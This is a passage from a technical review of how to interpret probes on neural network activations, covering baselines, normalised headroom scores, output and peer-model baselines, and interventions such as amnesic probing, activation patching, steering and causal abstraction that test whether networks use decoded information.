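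The training objective matters too. Kalburge and Lengyel trained their networks to give a single best estimate and never scored them on a probability. Their negative result may not apply to language models, because next-token prediction scores a model on the probabilities it assigns. But these are only the probabilities of tokens, so training encourages a network to compute the probability that a review is sincere only if doing so helps predict the words that follow.

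## How much of the score was already available from the input or the output?

A probe's score is hard to interpret until we know how well a simpler predictor, called a baseline, predicts the same variable. For example, looking up each English word's part of speech is already 86% accurate, so a probe that is 90% accurate may get most of its accuracy from the word itself and little from anything the network computed from the rest of the sentence. A baseline can use a crude description of the input, the network's own output, or the activations of a different network given the same text.

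### Adding the activation to a baseline

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains how it can mislead to train one probe on the baseline and another on the activation, then subtract the first score from the second. Suppose half the words in a text are nouns and half are verbs. Nine in ten words have only one possible label, and the rest, like "love", are nouns half the time. Suppose also that the activation records the label of each ambiguous word and nothing about the others.

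| What the probe receives | Usable information about the label |
|---|---|
| The word | 0.9 bits |
| The activation | 0.1 bits |
| Both | 1.0 bits |

Subtracting the separate scores gives −0.8 bits, which looks like a failure, although the activation contains exactly the information that the word lacks.

Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline B and another on B and the activation together, and takes the difference:

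I_V(A→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, A)

In the example this is 0.1 bits. The activation no longer loses credit for omitting what the baseline already supplies.

The result still depends on the decoder family. If the baseline is the whole text and we allow every decoder, the difference is zero for any activation, because the network computed the activation from that text. A narrow family can also miss information that the activation adds. In the toy example, if a is the baseline and b is the activation, linear decoders give a difference of zero for whether a equals b, even though a and b together determine the answer.

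Hewitt and Liang had suspected that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second because words are easier to identify from the first. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by using ELMo's word vectors as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap was due to information about the word that the second layer had lost.

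The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers above its word vectors. Measured by subtraction, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the fading was in information the word vectors already had, and that the information they lacked lasted much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word vectors didn't change the pattern across layers.

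### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain over the baseline also needs an upper reference point. A gain of 0.3 is nearly everything if the input allows 0.33, and a modest result if the input allows 0.9. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, supplies both ends of the scale. Let O be a restricted description of the input X. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(Y|O)] / Var(Y)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y|X)] / Var(Y)

headroom = ceiling − floor

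normalised score = (R² − floor) / headroom

The floor is the R² of the best possible prediction from O, and the ceiling is the R² of the best possible prediction from the full input. A probe can score below the floor, but a score at or below it is no evidence that the activation contains anything beyond O.

Garg tested this on simulated meta-analyses, where he could calculate both reference points. A meta-analysis combines many studies of the same effect. Each simulated study has an estimate and its sampling variance σ², and the true effects vary between studies with a hidden variance τ². The best estimate of the average effect weights each study by 1/(σ² + τ²). Small transformers received the estimates and sampling variances of 32 studies and had to predict the average effect. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe's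 target was the logarithm of the total weight, and O was the list of sampling variances.

Garg then switched to noisier studies, in which sampling variance contributed most of the uncertainty. These are the results for the largest transformer:

| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
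| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The noisier studies contain less information about τ², which can explain the fall in R² without any damage to the network's representation. The probe recovered about the same share of the available information (the rise from 78% to 82% is smaller than the variation between training runs). Conditional probing alone would have wrongly suggested damage, because with linear decoders throughout, the gain from adding the activation fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom for linear decoders also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share recovered stayed at 95%.

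However, the network's prediction error on its own task rose twelvefold. The error of an ideal statistician who knows τ² would have risen about sixfold, so the network's error went from 3% above this ideal to about twice the ideal. Uncertainty about τ² can't explain the doubling, because assuming an average value of τ² reduces accuracy by only a few per cent on such data. The total weight remained as extractable as the data allowed, so the network must have failed at some other step, perhaps in forming the weighted sum of the estimates or in turning that sum and the total weight into an answer.

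Headroom can disappear in two ways. Suppose Y depends on O and on a hidden variable Z, as the total weight depends on the sampling variances and τ². The headroom multiplied by Var(Y) equals the variance that the best full-input prediction still has once O is known, averaged over O. That variance is small if Y barely depends on Z:

headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z|O)] / Var(Y)

where L(O) is the steepest rate at which Y changes with Z. It is also small if the rest of the input, E, reveals little about Z:

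headroom ≤ M² I(E;Z|O) / (2 Var(Y))

where M is the largest change in Y that Z can cause and the mutual information is in nats. In the first case the floor rises towards the ceiling, and in the second the ceiling falls towards the floor. The noisier studies mostly produced the second, since the ceiling fell by 0.35 and the floor rose by only 0.08.

Floors can also differ between datasets that seem comparable. Garg probed scGPT, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies biologically. The floor was the score from measurement depth alone. On one dataset the probe's R² was 0.81 and the floor was 0.60, while on another the probe's R² was 0.57 and the floor was 0.13. The probe therefore recovered 57% of the headroom in the first and 52% in the second.

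### Four published findings about language models

Garg also computed floors for four well-known probing results. For text, O consisted of counts of n-grams, which are short sequences of characters or words. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because nobody can estimate how well a reader who knows everything could predict something like a city's location from the text alone. The table gives R² for places and accuracy for the rest, using the larger of two Llama-2 models where there was a choice.

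| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places around the world | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello board as black and white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello board as mine and yours, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
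| A user's level of education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −24% |

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes on Llama-2 recover the coordinates of named places. Spelling accounts for a surprising amount of this, presumably because names reveal their language and region. Both model sizes still scored well above the spelling floor for places around the world and in the United States. But a probe that read only a place's country would also beat the floor on the world data, so the result doesn't establish that the models have a detailed map. In New York City, where names often include a borough or a number, the floor's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.29 to 0.37. The larger model's score fell within that interval, and the smaller model scored below it, at 0.22.

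Gurnee and Tegmark also probed for dates. The probes recovered 75% to 86% of the headroom for the release dates of songs, films and books, but only 21% to 54% for news headlines.

For Othello, Garg's floor uses which player placed each disc but ignores any later flips. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this floor, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks flips. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", a linear probe recovered nearly all of the headroom above that floor. This agrees with the earlier finding that linear probes do much better with the relative labels.

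The −30% compares a linear probe with a non-linear baseline, which puts the probe at a disadvantage. But the conclusion held when Garg used linear decoders for both. Adding the activation to the disc placements lowered accuracy by 0.001 on black and white, and raised it by 0.18 on mine and yours.

*The Geometry of Truth* reported that a linear direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones. On most of its datasets, classifiers using only n-grams from the statements did little better than guessing. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, they were 97% to 99% accurate, so a probe's success when trained and tested on those statements shows very little. Stronger evidence comes from training on number comparisons and testing on statements about what Spanish words mean. The published probes were 97% accurate on this test, while the n-gram classifiers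 were at chance because the wording they learned from number comparisons doesn't help with the Spanish statements.

Cues from wording can also lead to wrong predictions when the wording changes. N-gram classifiers trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because a statement that begins with a big number tends to be true with "larger than" and false with "smaller than". The published probes scored 0.07 and 0.55 on the same test. Garg doesn't normalise scores when the floor is this far below chance.

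Yida Chen and coauthors trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. N-gram classifiers scored 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations, and every probe's accuracy was within the confidence interval of the matching n-gram score. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text was full of clues. When Garg trained the n-gram classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the text. These results don't rule out that Llama-2-Chat has an internal model of its users, but testing for one would require conversations that don't give the attribute away.

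### What the normalised score depends on

The formulas define the floor as the best possible prediction from O. Taken literally, this would make the floors for text useless, because an unlimited decoder could look up a place's coordinates from the n-grams of its name. Garg's floors for text instead measure usable information, meaning what a fixed set of decoders could learn from n-grams using the probe's own training examples. The remaining headroom therefore includes knowledge the network acquired in training as well as anything it computed from the text.

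A ceiling of 1 is too high for most variables, which makes a positive share look smaller than it is. The floor may be too low, because a better decoder might raise it, and that would make the share look larger than it is. When the headroom is tiny, small differences also become large percentages. For education, a probe about one percentage point less accurate than the floor scored −24%.

The choice of O can reverse the result. If the Othello floor uses only the move number and the position of the square, the linear probe for black and white recovers 33% of the headroom. Adding who placed each disc changes this to −30%. The choice hardly matters on other data. Garg fine-tuned a model to predict a property of molecules and probed it for the energy of an electron orbital. Four increasingly detailed floors changed the share of headroom recovered only from 71% to 69%. He recommends choosing O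 before looking at the probe's scores, and reporting several floors when none is the natural choice.

The normalised score subtracts a separate baseline, so it has the weakness that Hewitt and colleagues described. In the noun and verb example, applying the same formula to bits gives the activation a score of −800%. Garg's conditional version, which gives the probe both O and the activation, produces a score of 100%. In his experiments with matched linear decoders, the two versions led to the same conclusions.

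### The network's output as a baseline

If a network's output already reveals the variable, there is less reason to probe its internal activations. This matters most for probes that predict the network's mistakes, because its output probabilities already indicate how confident it is.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, studied linear probes for a language model's loss on each token, which is higher when the model gave the true next token a lower probability. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.514. Carmichael then removed from the score and the loss whatever a linear regression could explain using the highest probability the model gave to any token and the length of the activation vector. This lowered the correlation to 0.289. Also controlling for the entropy of the output distribution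 lowered it to 0.211.

Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and activation length removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). This is a percentage of a correlation coefficient, so it doesn't mean 60.3% of the bits were in the output. The variable here is also closely tied to the output by definition, so a probe for whether a noun is plural might lose much less.

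The remainder varied widely between models. It was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B, which are about the same size. The Pythia models share their training data and most of their training procedure, yet the remainder was about 0.10 in the three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other six.

Carmichael also tried a stronger control, a small neural network trained to predict the loss from the last layer's activations. In GPT-2, this left a correlation of 0.140, about half of what remained after controlling for confidence. The last layer's activations should determine the input text, and therefore everything the middle layers computed from it. So the result shows that a linear probe could extract some information from a middle layer that the small network couldn't extract from the last one.

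Controls like these depend on how much of the output we include. *What do your logits know?* compares the possibilities in models that answer questions about images. The images showed simple scenes with up to ten objects, and the questions asked whether a particular object, such as a blue sphere, was there. The answer was a single word, yes or no. Linear probes then tried to recover other facts from the logits, which are the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

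| What the probe reads | Object's colour | Object's size | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| The top two logits, "yes" and "no" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| As many top logits as the model has layers | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Fifteen times as many | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| The best hidden layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |

Some of the probes' success with colour and size comes from the question, which may mention them. But the probes also recovered attributes that the question didn't mention, and no question mentioned the number of other objects. When the researchers simulated a commercial service that reveals only 20 logits per answer, accuracy was 48% for colour and 67% for size.

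The full set of logits may contain as much information as the last layer. The logits are a linear function of the normalised final vector and usually far outnumber its coordinates, so the vector can normally be recovered from them linearly. A linear probe on all the logits can then compute anything that a linear probe on the normalised vector can. To claim that an activation contains something "beyond the output", we have to specify which part of the output we mean and which decoder may read it.

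### Hidden factual knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models know more facts than their outputs reveal. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and they define knowledge under a scoring method as the fraction of pairs in which the method scores the correct answer higher. For example, two correct phrasings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a method that ranks five of them correctly gets 0.83.

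External scores may use only the model's token probabilities. The three external scores tested were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model responds "True" when asked whether the answer is right. The internal score came from a linear classifier trained on the model's activations for a question and an answer to predict whether the answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

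The experiment used about 1,700 questions about who a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label a musician was on, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. On average over three models, the internal score was 40% better than the best external one in relative terms, which would be the difference between ranking 50% and 70% of answer pairs correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

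The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled answers and the external scores were not. A classifier trained on the model's token probabilities would also count as external under the definition, and the results with logits suggest that it could recover a good deal more than a single probability does. The 40% is therefore the gap between the classifier and three particular ways of reading the output. The gap still has practical value, since using the classifier to choose among sampled answers gave accuracy 12% higher, in relative terms, than using the model's default answer.

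### Another model as a baseline

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may have learned only which questions are hard. Another model's activations make a good baseline because they also reflect how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a target model (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B) would answer a question correctly. The probes used activations from the end of the question, before any answer, taken either from the target or from a different model of similar size.

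On the full test sets, a model's own activations were not consistently better than its peers' activations for predicting whether it would answer correctly. Only Gemma's did somewhat better than its peers', on factual questions, and Gemma's were also usually the best peer activations for predicting the other two models' success. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe on a peer's activations can therefore do well by detecting whether the peer itself will answer correctly.

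Ashuach and colleagues also tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the target's own activations predicted better than its peers' in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. They closed about 5% of the gap between the best peer's AUROC and a perfect 1, which is Garg's normalised score with a peer as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. The raw differences were small, at 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA in a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model. The advantage was absent in the early layers and became reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. There was no advantage in mathematics, and on one set of school problems the peers' activations predicted better at most depths.

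Testing on disagreements puts the peer at a disadvantage. If a probe on the peer's activations has learned to detect the peer's own success, its signal is wrong on every question where the two models differ. A probe on the target's activations could then score higher even if they contained nothing special about the target's own success, but only if the peer's activations contained a private signal about the peer. The results therefore suggest that some of these models' activations contain information about their own factual recall that other models' activations lack, but the 5% doesn't measure how much any one model has. Much of the predictive power came from the question itself. Probes for factual questions kept much of their performance when the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns.

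The simplest baseline for comparison with a model's activations is a classifier given only the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) used such classifiers to re-examine tests of whether language models can report their internal states. In one test, researchers label sentences according to the model's activations, for example by which side of a probe's boundary the activations fall on. They show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label a new one. Earlier studies had taken success as evidence that the model monitors its own activations. Singh and colleagues found that classifiers using only the input's word vectors predicted the labels equally well. When they changed the labels so that they could no longer be inferred from the sentence's meaning, the models' performance fell close to chance.

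Singh and colleagues propose that a valid test needs labels that have low mutual information with the text but high mutual information with the activations. The data processing inequality makes this impossible for ordinary activations, but the condition makes sense if we replace mutual information with usable information and use the same decoder family for the text and the activations.

An experimenter can satisfy the original condition by altering the activations directly, since the text then no longer determines them. In a second kind of test, researchers add a vector for a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they manipulated the prompt instead of the activations. Three models with public weights couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference, so their success at detecting injections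 may come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

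## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A successful probe shows that someone with the probe can extract a variable from the activations. Whether this matters depends on who needs the information. An engineer who monitors a model from outside needs only a good score on held-out data. The same is true of someone who adapts the network to a new task by training only a new linear classifier on its last layer. That classifier is a linear probe, so the probe's score predicts how well the adapted network will do.

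Unlike the probe, the network's next layers have weights that are already fixed. These layers may not use the directions that the probe reads, or may read the same variable from other directions. To find out, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists faced this problem first. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the "decoder's dictum", the inference that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence about what the activity represents. They use "representation" to mean a state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

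The case for the dictum is that a neuron that receives signals from many others can compute something like a weighted sum of them, as a linear classifier can. So if a linear classifier can read a variable from those signals, a neuron further along could too. Researchers defend linear probes on transformers with the same argument.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" because they will use any weighted sum that separates the experimenter's labels, whether or not any neuron computes that sum. Nobody is sure which signal the classifier uses even in the best-known result, the decoding of line angles from the primary visual cortex. The signal might be a slight preference for certain angles in each block of tissue, a bias in how the cortex maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the image.

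Ritchie and colleagues also consider three objections. The first is that no working scientist believes the dictum, to which they respond with examples from prominent studies and reviews. The second is that the dictum might hold for whichever brain region gives the best decoding. But in one study, classifiers identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from area V5/MT+, which specialises in motion. The third is that decoding might be enough if it also predicts behaviour. In a shape-recognition task, two regions carried information about the shape, but the information was stronger when people answered correctly in only one of those regions. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as better evidence, but point out that a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses even if that region isn't the source.

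A decoder may succeed without sharing the brain's format. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. This worked because the two systems map onto each other systematically.

Some of these problems come from brain scanners, which average over thousands of neurons, and don't arise for networks, because researchers can record activations exactly. But linear classifiers can still use any information that helps them predict a variable, whether or not the network uses it. This weakens the dictum, especially if probes often succeed on variables the network doesn't use. Suppose a network has a 50% chance of using a given variable, and that probes succeed on 95% of the variables it uses and 80% of those it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the probability that the network uses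 the variable to only 54%. If probes succeeded on just 10% of unused variables, a success would raise it to 90%.

### Decodable but useless for the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on data in which a variable couldn't help with the task. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For one experiment they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 in all. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose an answer. After training the network, they froze it and trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

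The probe did just as well as on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, where guessing gives 50%:

| Variable | Trained on ordinary data | Trained on data where the variable is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

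Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

The control had two weaknesses. The software that sorted sentences by tense agreed with the reference labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. Training also puts no pressure on the network to remove a variable that never changes. But in a further experiment with artificial data, the variable changed randomly and independently of the right answer, and probes still recovered it well above chance. Training evidently leaves some information that the task doesn't need, so a probe's success is only weak evidence that the network uses what the probe reads.

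### Conditions for a representation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into testable conditions. Under these conditions, activations represent a variable if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the activation for a particular input can, at least in principle, misrepresent the variable.

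A successful probe shows that an activation contains information about a variable. To test whether the network uses that information, we need to change the activation so that it contains less information about the variable, while leaving other information alone. If the network uses the variable, its output should then get worse in an expected way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, "is" and "are" should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, that doesn't show it was using grammatical number, because "was" is also singular.

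The meaning of "reduces the information" again depends on the decoder. Nobody knows how the later layers read the activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention must make every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in less certain about the variable, while leaving the predictions of probes for other variables roughly unchanged. This gives a principled reason to choose decoders that resemble what the rest of the network could compute.

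Misrepresentation matters because people often want to explain a network's mistakes. For example, BERT might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would edit the activation so that the stand-in probes label "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then be more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

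### Removing the decoded directions

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting what linear probes can read. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that the directions the classifier used are gone.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its directions too, until a classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always naming the commonest value.
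4. Pass the edited activations to the network's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

The method was applied to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 coordinates. The control removed as many random directions as the method did. The last three columns give word-prediction accuracy.

| Variable | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Before | Random directions removed | Variable removed |
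|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

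The probes identified the starts and ends of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% achievable by always guessing the more common value, yet removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so the word-prediction layer probably depends on it.

The result for phrases applies only to the last step of the network, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The input in this experiment also included the word BERT was predicting, which made the task easy. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. So BERT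 may make some use of the information, although the effect is small.

Elazar and colleagues also report that a variable's probe accuracy had almost no correlation with its importance for word prediction. But raw accuracies are hard to compare across variables, because always answering "not a named entity" is 86% accurate, while always giving the most common grammatical relation is only 11% accurate. Subtracting each variable's baseline from its probe accuracy raises the rank correlation with importance from about −0.09 to 0.77. Six variables are too few to establish either correlation, so the experiment doesn't show that probe scores are unrelated to use in general. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a probe can score highly on information the network doesn't use.

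### Swapping activations between inputs

Another test, activation patching, replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from a different input. Huang and Chang (2025) used it on a vision transformer in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. This kind of network cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each patch at every layer. It bases its answer on an extra vector, the CLS token, which collects information from the whole image. Their network had 12 layers and could count from one to ten black shapes on a grid without error.

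To test one patch at one layer, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the network on an image with two shapes, A and B, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same image without B, for which it answers "one".
3. Repeat this second run, but replace A's vector at the chosen layer with the one saved from the first image.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and see whether the answer moves towards "two".

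Swapping the vector for A made no difference in the early layers, but in the middle layers it changed the answer from one to two. Since A is present in both images, its vector must have carried something about the rest of the image that later layers used. Yet linear probes could recover the total count only poorly from these vectors.

The pattern reversed in the last layers, where probes recovered the count from the shapes' patches with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token also passed 90% in the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that until then, attention keeps bringing new information from the patches into the CLS token, so a swapped value doesn't last.

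The general pattern held on 20 pairs of images, but the two halves of the result aren't equally strong. After the last attention step, a patch can't affect the answer, however much information it contains, so the architecture explains why some of the decodable information goes unused. The weak decodability in the middle layers may partly reflect a lack of data, since only 750 of the 1,000 images were used for training and each vector has 768 coordinates. A probe with more examples, or a non-linear one, might have recovered the count much better. In images with more shapes, though, the swaps moved the answer towards the right count without always reaching it, which suggests that the middle layers carried only a rough count.

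Swapping a whole vector changes everything in it at once, so the swap also doesn't show which variable mattered. Researchers therefore look for pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. Harding adds that the method assumes the network represented the second input correctly. If it didn't, the swap inserts the wrong value.

### Which part of a probe matters?

Even if a network uses a direction that a probe has found, the probe's largest weights may not show what the network relies on. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.98. They instructed the model to give wrong answers about whether statements were true. They split its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a list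 of 16,384. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the input.

They ranked the features once by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights, and once by how much a small change in each feature affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is more than the two or three expected by chance. They then removed sets of 16 features, or the probe's whole direction, and counted how many answers changed.

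| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| Features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The title overstates these results. Removing the probe's direction changed more answers than removing any of the sets of features. The most effective set also came from the probe, because Tiwari and colleagues chose its features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and how strongly they were active, without looking at the model's answers. The simpler method of ranking features by the probe's weights alone, which can give a high rank to a feature that is rarely active, failed.

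It is also unclear whether the removal affected information about truth. Removing the features near the top of both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Removing a feature that usually pushes the model towards "True" would have this effect even if the feature carried no information about which statements are true. Setting each feature to its average instead of zero would help separate the two explanations.

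Sensitivity can also change during training while decodability keeps rising. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gradient of a model's training loss lies in the directions a probe uses, compared with random directions and those of a probe trained on random labels. For parts of speech in Pythia-1B, this share peaked early and then fell, although the probe's score stayed high. For nine of 12 variables in this model and 11 of 12 in a smaller one, the share first peaked before the probe's score rose most steeply. However, a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, and in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the features with the largest gradients had little effect.

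### Steering towards another value

A researcher can also try to change a variable's value instead of removing it. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, did this with categories such as places that are part of France, which include Paris. For each category, they estimated a direction in the activations of its members. They measured decoding by checking whether the direction that best matched an activation belonged to the right category. To measure control, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

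Decoding accuracy and steering success could differ widely. For categories of organisms, decoding was 90% accurate in Llama 3.2 3B and steering succeeded 65% of the time. In Qwen3 14B, decoding was 80% accurate, but steering succeeded only 12% of the time. Directions estimated from one subject, such as places, often helped decode categories in another subject but rarely worked for steering in that subject.

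A success is informative because random changes of the same size almost never worked (0.1% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 56% for the estimated directions). A failure is harder to interpret, because the change may have been too small or the model may use the category in a form that adding a vector doesn't alter. Qwen3 14B might therefore rely on the categories just as much as the Llama models do.

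Sakata and colleagues also looked for the kind of expected change that Harding's test requires. When they edited only the country of the town of Tiberias, from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also preferred "Northern Africa" to "Western Asia" and "Africa" to "Asia". Across places for which all three levels should have changed, the model's preference changed for the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. These effects fit the geographic hierarchy, but the model can't always have worked out the continent from the new country, since the continent changed about twice as often.

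### Tests of use also depend on a decoder

Removing a variable can damage others, because the same coordinates carry information about many variables. In an extreme case from Elazar and colleagues' experiment, removing grammatical relations took out 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much harm. When the researchers gave the correct labels back to the word-prediction layer and retrained it, accuracy recovered to only 73.8%, so the procedure had removed much more than grammatical relations. For the other five variables, accuracy recovered to at least 92.7%. Newer concept-erasure methods, such as LEACE, remove far fewer directions but can still affect any variable that shares them.

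Linear removal can also leave information that later layers use non-linearly, so the network's behaviour may not change. Non-linear interventions could address this, but they create a more serious problem.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network receives two pairs of symbols and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. One algorithm would first work out whether each pair matches, then compare the two results. To test whether the network does this, a researcher

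1. chooses an invertible function, called an alignment map, that converts the activation into new coordinates, and assigns some of them to the variable "the first pair matches";
2. runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from one run to the other, and converts the result back into an activation;
3. checks whether the network's answer is what the algorithm would give if somebody changed its variable in the same way.

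Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of correct answers. Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions and train it to maximize this accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction on the map, almost any network matches any algorithm perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible answer has an activation that produces it. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and then choose a new activation that makes the remaining layers produce the required answer. The match then comes from the map's own computation, just as a powerful probe can learn a task that the network never performed.

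This happened in practice too. With non-linear maps, randomly initialised networks reached more than 80% on the task with pairs. Randomly initialised language models reached 100% on a task that requires working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The method would therefore attribute an algorithm to networks that have had no chance to learn it.

Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps find every variable everywhere. There is no principled way to choose a point in between. Tests of use therefore need the same precautions as probes. A researcher should state which maps the test allows and also run it on an untrained network. In the language models, the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so the map's complexity may provide information that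 accuracy alone doesn't.

The dilemma affects some interventions more than others. Huang and Chang swapped whole vectors, which requires no map, so the effects on the network's answers were real, but they couldn't tell which variable caused them. A map is needed to claim that a particular variable inside the vector caused the effects.

### Why probe without a claim about use?

Hewitt argues that if a system knows whatever it makes easier to predict, then how easily we can extract a variable is worth measuring even when the network never uses it. In his example, a gold box prints 3SAT solutions and does nothing with them, but anyone who can read them benefits.

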